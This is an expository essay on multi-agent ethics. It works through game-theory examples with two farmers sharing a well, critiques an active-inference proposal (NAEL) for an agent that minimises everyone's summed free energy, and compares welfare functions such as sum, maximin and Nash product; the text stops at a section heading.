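# Multi-agent ethics: joint objectives, collective welfare and free-riding

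## Agents, objectives and games: the terms needed

Multi-agent ethics is the study of how an agent ought to choose when its choice affects others and the result also depends on what they choose. The agent may be a person, a firm, a government or a computer program. The subject's standards for what makes a situation better or worse for a group come from moral philosophy and welfare economics, and its account of interaction comes from game theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines game theory as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, judged by those agents' own preferences, that perhaps none of them intended. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025), a summary of doctoral work on building moral principles into software agents, argues that ethics involves several agents from the start, because it involves one party's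 concern for another.

Two farmers, Ines and Tomas, draw water from the same small well in a dry summer. At the start of the season, each sets a pump to run sparingly or freely without seeing the other's setting. Ines wants the best outcome for both of them and values Tomas's harvest as much as her own. She can't choose a setting from this goal alone, because the outcome also depends on Tomas's pump. If they both pump sparingly, the well lasts and both fields yield, but if he pumps freely, the water she saves ends up on his field. Multi-agent ethics studies whether one agent reasoning as Ines does can bring a whole group to the outcome that is best for it or, equivalently, minimise a cost that many agents share.

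*NAEL* (2025), short for Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic, also gives the question a technical form. It describes an artificial agent using active inference, a theory in which agents constantly predict what they will observe and act to narrow the gap between prediction and observation. Such an agent ordinarily minimises its own expected free energy, a quantity that is higher when the agent expects to miss its preferred observations or a chance to learn. The NAEL agent also estimates the free energy of other agents and of the environment, and adds these estimates to what it minimises. This objective function roughly formalises Ines's attitude, and the agent faces the same difficulty she does because the other agents are acting too.

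### The basic terms

The standard model of such a situation is the normal-form game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a finite set of agents, a finite set of actions for each agent, and a function for each agent that assigns a number to every combination of actions. All agents choose at the same time, possibly at random, and each then receives the number its function assigns to the chosen combination.

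That number is the agent's *utility*, which represents how good the outcome is for that agent, or how strongly the agent prefers it. If Ines harvests three tonnes of beans and cares about nothing else for herself, her utility might be 3. A cost is a negative utility, so minimising cost is the same as maximising utility. A *joint action* is the list of actions taken, one for each agent. For example, "Ines sparingly, Tomas freely" is one of the four joint actions available to the farmers.

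A *joint objective* is a single quantity, depending on what all agents do, that is to be minimised or maximised. Examples are the amount of water left in the well in September and the farmers' combined harvest. Of these, only the harvest is defined by how the farmers fare, because it is the sum of their individual utilities. A *welfare function* is a rule that turns the list of individual utilities into one number for the group. Albrecht and colleagues define welfare as the plain sum, W = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, so two farmers with utilities of 3 each have a welfare of 6. Other welfare functions, such as the product of the utilities or the utility of whoever is worst off, can rank the same outcomes differently.

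An agent's *best reply* is the action that best serves its own objective, given what the others do. If Tomas is waiting at the north gate and Ines wants to meet him, her best reply is to go there. An agent's objective is whatever it pursues, selfish or not, so an agent devoted to everybody's welfare also has best replies. These often differ from those of a selfish agent in the same situation.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a joint action in which every agent's action is a best reply to the others'. The two farmers are in equilibrium when both are at the north gate, because neither would gain by moving to the south gate alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided that agents may choose at random. In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player picks each move at random a third of the time. An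 equilibrium is stable, but it isn't necessarily the best outcome for the agents. As Albrecht and colleagues point out, each agent does as well as it can against the others' present behaviour, but all of them might do better if several changed their actions together.

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* when no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. If two people each want as much bread as possible, dividing ten loaves equally is efficient, and so is giving all ten to one of them, but throwing a loaf away is not. Efficiency is therefore a weak requirement that doesn't specify who gets what. Maximising the sum of utilities is a stronger one. An outcome with the highest possible sum must be Pareto efficient, because any change that helped someone and hurt no one would raise the sum further. But a Pareto efficient outcome need not have the highest sum, as in the farmers'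 example.

### Two games

Suppose the harvests depend on pumping as follows. The first number in each cell is Ines's utility and the second is Tomas's. Cooperating means pumping sparingly, and defecting means pumping freely.

| | Tomas cooperates | Tomas defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ines defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose for now that each farmer cares only about their own harvest. If Tomas cooperates, Ines gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Tomas defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is her best reply either way, and the same holds for him. So both defect and get 1 each, for a total of 2, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them a total of 6.

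Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the game. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient, because moving from 1, 1 to 3, 3 helps both farmers, while moving away from any of the other three outcomes hurts at least one of them. The outcomes that give one farmer 5 and the other 0 are efficient even though their total is 5, less than the total of 6 at 3, 3.

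The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form. The payoffs are T for the sole defector (temptation), R for mutual cooperation (reward), P for mutual defection (punishment) and S for the sole cooperator (sucker). The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. The case for defecting depends only on the order of each player's own payoffs, so it doesn't require comparing Ines's payoffs with Tomas's. But ranking the total of 6 for mutual cooperation above the total of 2 for mutual defection is meaningful only if a unit of her harvest counts for as much as a unit of his.

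The order also does not guarantee that mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff. That requires R to be at least half of T + S, which holds for the numbers above because 3 exceeds 2.5. If the temptation rises from 5 to 8, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the total is 8 when one farmer pumps freely and the other holds back, compared with 6 when both hold back. An agent that wanted the largest total would then have to want one farmer to lose out, and might well question whether the total was the right objective.

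Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, devised the game in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom can go free by informing on the other. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the players did not settle into constant defection. Nash commented on a draft of their report that this did not make defection irrational in a single round. Repetition lets players reward or punish earlier moves, which the table above does not account for.

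The dilemma can arise even among unselfish agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, selfish or not, may all have less success than if they had not pursued them individually. If the farmers were replaced with two village councils, each wholly devoted to its own villagers, the numbers in the table could stay the same. Concern for others is therefore not enough to remove the dilemma, because the agents' objectives have to overlap in the right way.

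In the next game, the players' objectives overlap completely. Ines and Tomas want to meet at one of two gates, and neither minds which. They always receive the same utility, so each cell of the table needs only one number. The figures come from the coordination game in Albrecht and colleagues.

| | Tomas at gate A | Tomas at gate B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ines at gate A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ines at gate B** | 0 | 10 |

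This is a *common-interest game*, one in which all agents rank the outcomes the same way. Neither agent gains by letting the other down, but they still have to choose the same gate without talking, and a shared goal does not ensure that they will. The Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, is a game of mixed motives because both farmers prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1 but disagree about 5, 0 and 0, 5. It is also the smallest example of a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all are worse off if none cooperates than if all do.

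Most situations of interest involve mixed motives. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) places these in the broad middle between pure common interest and pure conflict, and counts the vast majority of games in a well-known taxonomy as either common-interest or mixed. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls the common-interest setting particularly easy, and also uncommon because real relationships almost always contain some conflict. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (2023) also divides research on learning programs into common-interest and mixed settings, and finds problems in both. When a whole team receives a single shared reward, a program cannot tell whose action earned it. Individual rewards are easier to learn from, but games that use them have many equilibria that fall short of the best outcome.

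### Planner, team member and lone altruist

The phrase "an agent that does what is best for everyone" can describe three different positions, and a conclusion that holds in one may fail in another. The well example illustrates this, with the total harvest as the joint objective.

A *planner* controls every action. In the pump example, a planner sets both pumps to run sparingly and gets the total of 6. The planner doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do, only find the best option on a list. Albrecht and colleagues call the machine version central learning, in which a single program picks the actions of all agents and so reduces a multi-agent problem to a single-agent one. They note several limits. First, the program needs one number to maximise, so unless all agents already share a reward, somebody has to decide how to combine their rewards. Second, the number of joint actions grows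 exponentially with the number of agents; three agents with six actions each already have 216. Third, the agents may be physically scattered, with no way for a centre to direct them. Woodgate raises a similar worry about ethical software that presumes a central authority, since such an authority may not be feasible everywhere.

A *team member* controls only its own action but shares one joint objective with all the other agents. If both farmers care about the total, each values mutual cooperation at 6, a single defection at 5 and mutual defection at 2. Ines then does better by cooperating whatever Tomas does (6 against 5 if he cooperates, 5 against 2 if he defects), and the same is true for him, so they reach the planner's result without a planner. They may fail to do so at the gates, where Ines's best action depends on where Tomas goes. One remedy in Albrecht and colleagues is for every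 agent to carry a copy of the planner's policy, work out the whole joint action and perform its own part. This works if all the agents see the full state and hold the same copy. When each sees only part of the state, it may be impossible to split the central policy this way.

A *lone altruist* holds the joint objective among others who do not. Suppose Ines cares about the total and Tomas only about his own field. Her cooperating gives him 3 or 4 more units, depending on what he does, and leaves her with 2 or 1 fewer, so it is right by her objective in either case. Defecting is likewise always right by his, so she gets 0 and he gets 5. The total is 5 rather than the 2 that mutual defection would produce, which is an improvement by her standard, though Tomas receives all of it and she loses the 1 unit she would have had. She cannot raise the total to 6 by adjusting her own pump, because that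 requires Tomas to cooperate too.

Even that improvement depends on the exact payoffs. Suppose that the sole cooperator ends up with −4 instead of 0, because her crop fails and she still has debts to pay. The order of the payoffs is unchanged, so the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. But if Tomas pumps freely, Ines's restraint now brings the total to 1, below the 2 of mutual defection. If she expects him to defect and wants the highest total, she should defect too. In general, cooperating with a defector raises the total only when S + T is greater than 2P, which the usual definition of a Prisoner's Dilemma does not require. Unlike a planner, a lone altruist may therefore need to predict what others will do to know what she ought to do.

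Woodgate reports simulations of berry harvesting in which learning agents follow a rule that gives priority to whoever is worst off. Societies of these agents were fairer, with higher welfare and more cooperative norms, than societies of agents without the rule. Because the comparison is between whole societies, it supports the claim that a principle works well when everybody follows it, but it should not be used to predict how a single rule-following agent would fare among agents that ignore the rule.

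### Three questions

Ines's problem divides into three questions. The first is what the joint objective should include. Adding 3 and 3 assumes that her harvest and his are measured on the same scale, and preferring a total of 8 that leaves one farmer with nothing assumes that distribution does not matter. Both assumptions need a defence, and without one it is unclear what "best for everyone" means.

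The planner can reach an objective's optimum by its own choice alone. But at the gates, Ines and Tomas may both want exactly the right thing and still end up in different places.

The last is whether the others will do their part. Tomas may agree that 6 is better than 5 and still pump freely, because the 5 would be his. With two farmers, Ines at least knows whom to talk to. In a large group that contributes to a common benefit, such as clean air, each member can enjoy the benefit without contributing, which is called *free-riding*. One member's restraint may also make no noticeable difference.

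## One agent that minimises everyone's cost

Before anyone can build Ines's attitude into a machine, somebody has to write it down as a quantity that the machine can minimise. Bianca Maria Lerma and Rafael Peñaloza of the University of Milano-Bicocca did this unusually explicitly in October 2025. In *NAEL* they hold that ethical actions are those that help to minimise *global expected free energy*, a sum with one term for every agent and one more for the environment:

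Global expected free energy = E[F₁] + E[F₂] + … + E[Fₙ] + F(environment)

The agent estimates this sum for each possible action and takes the one with the lowest estimate. Whether the result would be good for everyone depends partly on what a free energy is.

### What an active inference agent minimises

Active inference began in theoretical neuroscience. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes it as a framework in which perceiving, acting and learning all reduce an agent's uncertainty under a *generative model* of its environment. Such a model assigns a probability P(o, s) to each pair of an observation o and a hidden state s of the world.

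Ines, for instance, cannot see the water in the well, but she can hear how the pump runs. Suppose her model gives high water a probability of 80%, and the pump splutters one time in eight when the water is high and three times in four when it is low. The probability of high water and a splutter is then 0.1, and the probability of low water and a splutter is 0.15, so the total probability of a splutter is 0.25. By Bayes' rule, if she hears a splutter, she should be 0.1/0.25, or 40%, confident that the water is high, which is the *true posterior*.

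With two states the arithmetic is easy, but in a realistic model the true posterior takes too long to compute. The agent holds an approximate belief Q(s) instead, and improves it by lowering its *variational free energy*:

F = E[ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)] = D(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)) − ln P(o)

Here E is an average weighted by Q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief is from the true posterior and is zero only when the two coincide. The term ln P(o) is the log evidence. Its negative, −ln P(o), measures how improbable the observation was under the model. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (2017) calls this negative *surprisal* to distinguish it from the feeling of surprise.

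If Ines ignores the splutter and stays 80% confident, her free energy is about 1.72, the sum of 0.33 of divergence and 1.39 of surprisal. Lowering her confidence to 40% removes the divergence. No change in her beliefs about the water affects the surprisal, which depends only on how improbable a splutter was in her model. With the model fixed, she can lower her future surprisal only by acting so that she hears fewer splutters. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes the same two options for an agent, changing its beliefs or seeking out the parts of the world that conform to them.

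To choose between plans, the agent needs a forecast, its *expected free energy*:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

In this formula, π is a plan and C stands for the agent's preferences. The first expectation is the plan's *pragmatic value*, which is high when the plan leads to observations the agent prefers. Active inference writes preferences as probabilities. *From self-organizing systems to subjective temporal extension* (2024) explains that these preferences are prior beliefs that assign high probability to whatever the agent prefers to observe. If Ines's preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to a smooth-running pump and 0.1 to a spluttering one, her cost is −ln 0.9, or 0.11, when the pump runs smoothly and −ln 0.1, or 2.30, when it splutters.

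The second expectation is the plan's *epistemic value*, the average amount by which its results would change her beliefs about the hidden state. Suppose that pumping immediately has a pragmatic cost of 1.0 and she learns nothing from it. Lowering a lamp into the well first delays the watering and raises the pragmatic cost to 1.5, but it shows her which of two equally likely possibilities is true, which has an epistemic value of ln 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting epistemic value from pragmatic cost gives 1.0 for pumping immediately and 0.81 for using the lamp first, so she fetches the lamp because that plan has the lower score. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) shows that this score can also be split into the divergence between expected and preferred observations and the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the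 state. *NAEL* calls these two terms *risk* and *ambiguity*.

*NAEL* writes each agent's term as E[F], the expectation of its variational free energy, which is not the same as the expected free energy, G. Variational free energy equals the distance between the agent's new belief and its prior one, minus how well the new belief accounts for the observation. A large change of belief therefore raises F but lowers G. Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argue in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), which Lerma and Peñaloza cite for their guiding principle, that the natural extension of variational free energy into the future is not G. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) states that G fails the conditions for such an extension, and *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models* (2021) also finds that G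 does not have the required form.

The difference matters for a sum over agents, because a plan that will teach the neighbours a lot scores better if their terms are G and worse if they are literally E[F]. Lerma and Peñaloza want agents that explore for information, so G is the more charitable reading.

### Dividing the water of the Arid Valley

The NAEL architecture has three layers. In the perception layer, neural networks build the generative model from sensor data. The ethical reasoning layer combines three logics. Deontic logic handles obligations, permissions and prohibitions. Standpoint logic tracks what holds from each other agent's perspective. Subjective logic splits the agent's opinion of a proposition into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. This layer removes actions that violate a norm or are too likely to violate one. The action selection layer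 then picks the remaining action with the lowest global expected free energy, and the cycle starts again.

In Lerma and Peñaloza's example, an agent divides a limited water supply each day among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary in the drought-stricken Arid Valley. One possible norm is that a community which has gone a day without water must receive some the next day. The agent compares two plans. Plan 1 gives 70% of the water to the first community, 30% to the second and none to the sanctuary. Plan 2 gives 40% to each community and 20% to the sanctuary. Lerma and Peñaloza write that plan 1 may fulfil more immediate obligations, but that plan 2 may do better in the long run by preserving biodiversity. The agent chooses plan 2 if that plan has the lower global expected free energy.

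The paper calls this a simplified simulation but reports no measured results. It gives no free energies for the two plans, no record of runs and no comparison with another method. The example therefore shows only how the parts are meant to fit together.

Even as an illustration, the example leaves unclear whether the norms take priority over the total. In the description of the architecture, the norms remove forbidden actions before the agent adds anything up. In the example, the agent may choose plan 2 even where it conflicts with short-term obligations, because the lower total serves a broader ethical imperative. If the total can override the norms, they are closer to advice than to limits on what the agent may do to anyone for the sake of a lower total.

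Since the paper has no figures, here are some invented ones for the expected free energy of each party.

| | First community | Second community | Sanctuary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan 1** | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| **Plan 2** | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

Plan 2 costs the first community 1 more than plan 1 does, but it saves the second community 0.5 and the sanctuary 3, so the agent chooses plan 2. If the modeller had expressed the first community's cost on a scale four times as large, its entries would be 4 and 8, the totals would be 13 for plan 1 and 13.5 for plan 2, and the agent would choose plan 1. The sanctuary would lose all its water, although nobody's need for water in the valley had changed.

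The claim that such an agent does what is best for everyone needs four premises, which Lerma and Peñaloza do not list separately:

1. An agent's free energy measures what matters to that agent.
2. It is meaningful to add up the free energies of different agents.
3. The agent that is choosing can estimate the others' free energies.
4. By choosing its own action so as to minimise the sum, the agent brings about the lowest sum that any joint action could produce.

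### Predictable and bad

Suppose a village's taps have long been dry nine days out of ten. If the probabilities in the village's free energy represent what the villagers have learned to expect, a dry day has a cost of 0.11 and a day of running water has a cost of 2.30, so an agent that minimised this cost would keep the taps dry. If the probabilities instead represent what the villagers prefer, with 0.9 for running water, the two costs are swapped and the agent would deliver the water. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so the agent's benevolence comes entirely from the preferences that somebody wrote into the model.

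Philosophers call the single-agent version of this worry the dark-room problem. An agent that wanted only to avoid surprise could shut itself in a dark, silent room. Defenders of the theory usually reply that a living creature's model includes strong expectations of food, warmth and company, which the room would not meet. The reply seems right, but those who give it concede that predictability alone doesn't make a life go well.

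Lerma and Peñaloza do give their water agent preferences. A function C ranks possible outcomes and can express how much weight community survival gets against ecological balance. Somebody has to choose that weight, though, and in a drought this choice is most of the ethical question. The need to choose it fits poorly with the paper's view that ethical behaviour emerges from minimising free energy. The agent may also shift the preferences in C as the drought continues. If those shifts follow what people have got used to, the agent's model drifts back towards the one in which dry taps carry almost no penalty.

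The paper makes the problem worse by describing variational free energy as the divergence between the agent's belief and the true posterior, although its formula also contains the log evidence. If free energy were only this divergence, any community with accurate beliefs would have a free energy of zero, however thirsty its members were.

The other detail concerns the sanctuary, where *NAEL* models ecological stability as entropy over the distribution of species and has an environment term that accounts for ecological uncertainty. Entropy is ln 4, or 1.39, when four species are equally common and zero when only one is left, so ecologists use it as an index of diversity. If the agent minimised a sum that included this entropy unchanged, its ideal sanctuary would contain a single species. Lerma and Peñaloza plainly want the opposite, so the term needs a minus sign or a target value, but they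 specify neither.

### Adding free energies

All free energies come in the same unit, the natural logarithm of a probability, but the size of an agent's numbers depends on how the modeller turned its interests into probabilities. The shared unit therefore doesn't by itself give active inference a common scale for different agents' welfare, something welfare economists have long argued over.

*Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) converts the payoffs of a game into preferences with a softmax function, which makes the probability of each outcome proportional to the exponential of its payoff. If a modeller multiplies one player's payoffs by four before the conversion, that player still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the differences between its costs are four times as large. Such a change reversed the choice in the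 Arid Valley. The number of sensors can have the same effect. If four independent water gauges represent the first community instead of one, and each gives its reading with the same probability as the single gauge did, the community's pragmatic cost quadruples, because the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add.

The sum also needs a list of agents, and the theory allows more than one such list. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, note that an active inference agent can consist of smaller agents and belong to a larger one. Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, simulates schools of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water. No individual fish estimates the direction in which the water gets darker, yet the school's movements fit a model in which the school holds a probabilistic belief about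 that direction. The total cost for a fish sanctuary could therefore include a term for each fish, one for the school, or both. Similarly, a village could enter the sum once or as two hundred households. Active inference supplies formulas for any of these lists but no reason to prefer one, and the choice of list can decide which plan has the lower total.

### Estimating other agents' costs

To estimate a neighbour's free energy, an agent needs a model of the neighbour's own model. Researchers are still working on this for pairs of agents. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* studies a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player's move does not always match its intention. The agent has to infer its opponent's intention from the noisy moves while learning how the opponent reacts, and even then the model assumes the agent knows how much noise there is. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference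 Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) gives each agent a separate model of its opponent, which it uses to simulate the opponent's expected free energy. The water agent would have to do this for two communities and a nature reserve. Lerma and Peñaloza acknowledge that evaluating the sum across many agents may be intractable.

Their formula also averages each agent's free energy over that agent's own beliefs. A community that wrongly believes the reservoir will refill next week expects little trouble, so its term stays low until the water runs out. To protect that community, the water agent would have to use its own forecast instead of the community's. Most people would probably want this, but it is a different formula, and it requires the agent to judge when it knows better than the people it serves.

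The agent's response to poor data is more worrying. According to *NAEL*, if the data from the second community are highly uncertain, the agent may reduce that community's ethical priority in proportion to the uncertainty. Suppose it applies the same rule to the sanctuary in the table above. Bad sensors produce an uncertainty of 0.9, so the agent gives the sanctuary's cost a tenth of its normal weight. The totals are now 4.6 for plan 1 and 4.8 for plan 2, so the agent chooses plan 1 and the sanctuary gets no water.

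Uncertainty about a cost is not in itself a reason to give it less weight. If the sanctuary's cost under plan 1 is equally likely to be 4 or 8, its expected value is 6, the same as if the agent knew the cost was 6. If the agent suspects that a figure is exaggerated, it might sensibly move the estimate towards a more plausible value without changing its weight. Reducing the weight would disadvantage the parties whose costs the agent has measured least, who may well be the poorest or the least able to speak for themselves.

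However, epistemic value gives the agent a reason to find out more, and the paper mentions reallocating sensing drones as the drought goes on. That would help if the drones' data arrives before the agent has to divide the day's water.

### One action and the joint minimum

The Arid Valley cannot test the last premise, because a single planner controls all the water there. When it minimises the sum over its own actions, it minimises it over all possible actions. Once other agents act as well, each agent can only find the lowest sum available given what the others do. This equals the lowest sum over all joint actions only if the others happen to be playing their part in a best joint action; otherwise it is higher. The NAEL agent assumes that other agents will behave predictably, unless it has evidence to the contrary, and acts as they expect within its ethical limits. This should improve everybody's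 forecasts, but it also tends to preserve the group's existing behaviour, even if it is bad.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide evidence that agents who each minimise their own free energy do not necessarily minimise the expected free energy of the whole group. They simulated repeated games, including two- and three-player variants of the Stag Hunt. Each agent held separate, explicit beliefs about the other players' internal states and used them to choose actions by pragmatic and epistemic value. The researchers used the group total to map each equilibrium's *basin of attraction*, the set of conditions from which play settles into that equilibrium.

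The Stag Hunt shows how this can happen. Two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In this illustration, whose payoffs are not from the study, each hunter gets 4 for a shared stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for hunting the stag alone. After the softmax conversion, a hunter's cost is 4.56 minus the payoff, which gives 0.56, 1.56 and 4.56 respectively.

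Leaving epistemic value aside, a hunter who thinks the other will go for the stag with probability p expects a cost of 4.56 − 4p from going for the stag and 1.56 from taking a hare. The stag is the better choice only if p is above 0.75. If both hunters start with p at 0.6, each reasons correctly and takes a hare. Seeing the other do the same lowers each hunter's confidence further. Their total cost stays at 3.12, although it would be 1.12 if both went for the stag.

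If both hunters have the NAEL objective, each minimises the sum of their two costs. Measured in payoffs, a hunter who goes for the stag expects a total of 3 + 5p, and one who takes a hare expects 6 − 3p, so the stag is better whenever p is above 0.375. The hunters who started at 0.6 now catch the stag. But two who start at 0.3 still take hares, and neither can lower the total cost alone, because a lone attempt at the stag would raise it from 3.12 to 6.12. So agents with the same objective can still fail to coordinate. Because the agents in the simulations each minimised their own expected free energy, the study is evidence against relying on individual minimisation. It does not show how a group built to Lerma and Peñaloza's formula would do in the same games.

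Some simulations are more favourable to individual minimisation. Kaufmann and colleagues placed two agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. Each agent had one target of its own and one it shared with the other, all equally desirable. The researchers added *theory of mind* (the ability to infer the partner's beliefs) and goal alignment, first separately and then together. Each addition improved the pair's performance, particularly when the best outcome for the individual was also the best for the pair.

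Kaufmann and colleagues stress that no outside incentive produced this alignment, but they did decide which agents could align their goals, and they gave every pair a target that suited both. Unlike the farmers, who gain by pumping freely, neither agent in this world gains by letting the other down. Kaufmann and colleagues also call the simulations exploratory.

Another option is to minimise the free energy of all the agents jointly during training, as Suri, Shi and colleagues (2022) do in *Surprise Minimizing Multi-Agent Learning with Energy-based Models*. The designer of the training process then takes over much of the planner's role, and can shape the whole team's behaviour in a way that a single agent joining unfamiliar agents cannot.

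### Free energy and equilibrium

Some researchers have looked for a theorem that connects individual and collective minimisation. Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics*, claim that the stationary points of a collective free energy correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. They give every coalition, meaning any subset of the agents, an energy E(C) that is lower the better the coalition does. For a probability distribution P over coalitions, the collective free energy is the average energy minus an entropy term:

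F(P) = E[E(C)] − H(P)/β

H(P) is the entropy of the distribution, and β increases as the agents become more rational. A standard calculation shows that F(P) is lowest when each coalition's probability is proportional to exp(−βE(C)), so low-energy coalitions are the most likely. The paper then argues that, at this point, no agent can reduce its own free energy by more than an amount of order 1/β if only that agent changes its behaviour. That would make the point an approximate Nash equilibrium, and an exact one in the limit of perfect rationality.

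The final step does not seem to follow. The proof limits how much one agent's deviation can lower the *collective* energy, then applies the same limit to that agent's *own* free energy. In the farmers' game, if both pump sparingly and Ines switches to pumping freely, she gains 2 while their combined payoff falls by 1.

A follow-up by Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues (2026), *Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, restates the theorem and defines a coalition's energy as minus the largest total utility it can achieve. The farmers are a counterexample to this version too. Together they can achieve 6, and neither can get more than 5 as a coalition of one. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the pair and on its best joint policy, in which both pump sparingly. But either farmer can still gain 2 by deviating, however large β is. The theorem would hold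 if each agent's utility were the coalition's total, but then the agents would already have a common interest.

Even a sound proof that minimising free energy leads to equilibrium would not show that it leads to the best outcome. The two farmers are in equilibrium when both pump freely, and the two hunters are in equilibrium when both take hares, even if each hunter cares about the total. Either pair would have to change together to reach the optimum.

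A stationary point, where small changes make no first-order difference, can be weaker still, because it may be a minimum, a maximum or neither. F(P) is convex, so its only stationary point is its minimum. The distinction matters for another theorem in the follow-up paper, about agents that each sense their surroundings with the precision that maximises their own contribution to the group. Bouchaffra and colleagues show, under simplifying assumptions, that the collective free energy is then stationary. They acknowledge that proving it is at a global minimum would need further convexity assumptions, although they say in their introduction that it is minimised.

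The simulations in the first paper do not settle the matter either. Bouchaffra and colleagues modelled 50 neurons, 30 fish and a team of five artificial agents. In all three models, an agent had the most influence on the group at intermediate sensory precision. The simulations did not test whether any group had reached an equilibrium, or how far it was from its optimum.

In *Free-Energy Equilibria*, a 2024 workshop paper by Hyland and colleagues, each agent minimises its own free energy, which captures the divergence between what it believes will happen and what it would prefer. The agents may have biased or mistaken models of the world. The paper defines equilibria for groups of these agents and proposes to study cooperation by contrasting those equilibria with joint minimisation of free energy. It extends ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules under which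 self-interested choices lead to the result the designer wants. For the two hunters who have settled on hares, the gap between the equilibrium and the joint minimum is 2, counting only pragmatic cost, and a rule that guaranteed each of them the other's help would close it.

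## Ways of measuring collective welfare

The NAEL agent adds up the costs of everyone it affects, but a planner can combine individual utilities in other ways, and the choice of method matters even when everyone agrees on how each person would fare. Suppose a third farmer, Vera, shares the well with Ines and Tomas, and a planner has to choose one of three watering plans. The table gives each farmer's utility under each plan, assuming for now that all utilities are on the same scale.

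| | Ines | Tomas | Vera | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plan A** | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| **Plan B** | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 210 |
| **Plan C** | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 256 |

All three plans are Pareto efficient, because switching from any one to another hurts somebody. We therefore can't use efficiency to choose between them. A planner who maximises the sum chooses plan A, one who maximises the minimum chooses plan B, and one who maximises the product chooses plan C.

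### Four welfare functions

The plain *sum* of utilities is the utilitarian welfare function, which John Harsanyi defended in 1955 with a theorem about choice under risk. If the planner moves from plan C to plan A, Ines and Tomas gain 2 each and Vera loses 3, so the sum rises by 1. It would also rise by 1 if Vera were the richest of the three and fell from 40 to 37. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, from an online textbook on utilitarianism, compares this reasoning with prudence. People visit the dentist because the later benefit outweighs the discomfort, and utilitarians extend this weighing from one life to many. Critics reply that the dentist's patient gets the later benefit, while Vera gets nothing in return for her loss.

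The *weighted sum* is W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where each weight w is a positive number that might reflect an agent's need or the number of people it represents. If Ines and Tomas each have a weight of 1 and Vera has a weight of w, the totals are 20 + w for plan A, 13 + 5w for plan B and 16 + 4w for plan C. Plan A wins if w is below 4/3, plan C wins if it is between 4/3 and 3, and plan B wins above that. So the planner can justify any of the three plans by adjusting Vera's weight. Equal weights need a justification too. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study how to train one language model on feedback from several groups with conflicting preferences, and describe their equal weighting of the groups as a normative choice.

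The *minimum*, W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ), is the utility of whoever is worst off, and the rule of maximising it is called *maximin*. The berry-harvesting agents in Woodgate's simulations followed a rule of this kind. If the planner moves from plan C to plan B, Vera gains 1 unit, Ines loses 1 and Tomas loses 2. This raises the minimum from 4 to 5, and the planner would accept much larger losses for Ines and Tomas as long as both stayed above 4.

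Maximin ranks plan A equal to a plan that leaves all three farmers with 1. The *leximin* rule fixes this by comparing the worst-off first, then, if they are level, the second worst-off, and so on. It ranks plan A above (1, 1, 1) because the second-lowest utility is 10 instead of 1. Strictly speaking, leximin is a ranking, not a welfare function, because no formula that assigns one number to each outcome can reproduce it, as Endriss notes in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2010).

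The *product*, W = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, is called *Nash welfare* because John Nash used it to solve bargaining problems. It depends on proportional changes in utility. Moving from plan C to plan A multiplies Ines's and Tomas's utilities by 1.25 each and Vera's by 0.25, so the product falls to 39% of its value under plan C. Under Nash welfare, a small transfer is justified if the gainer's utility rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls, as Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis state in *The Price of Fairness*.

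### One family with an inequality parameter

For positive utilities, the sum, the product and the minimum all belong to one family of welfare functions:

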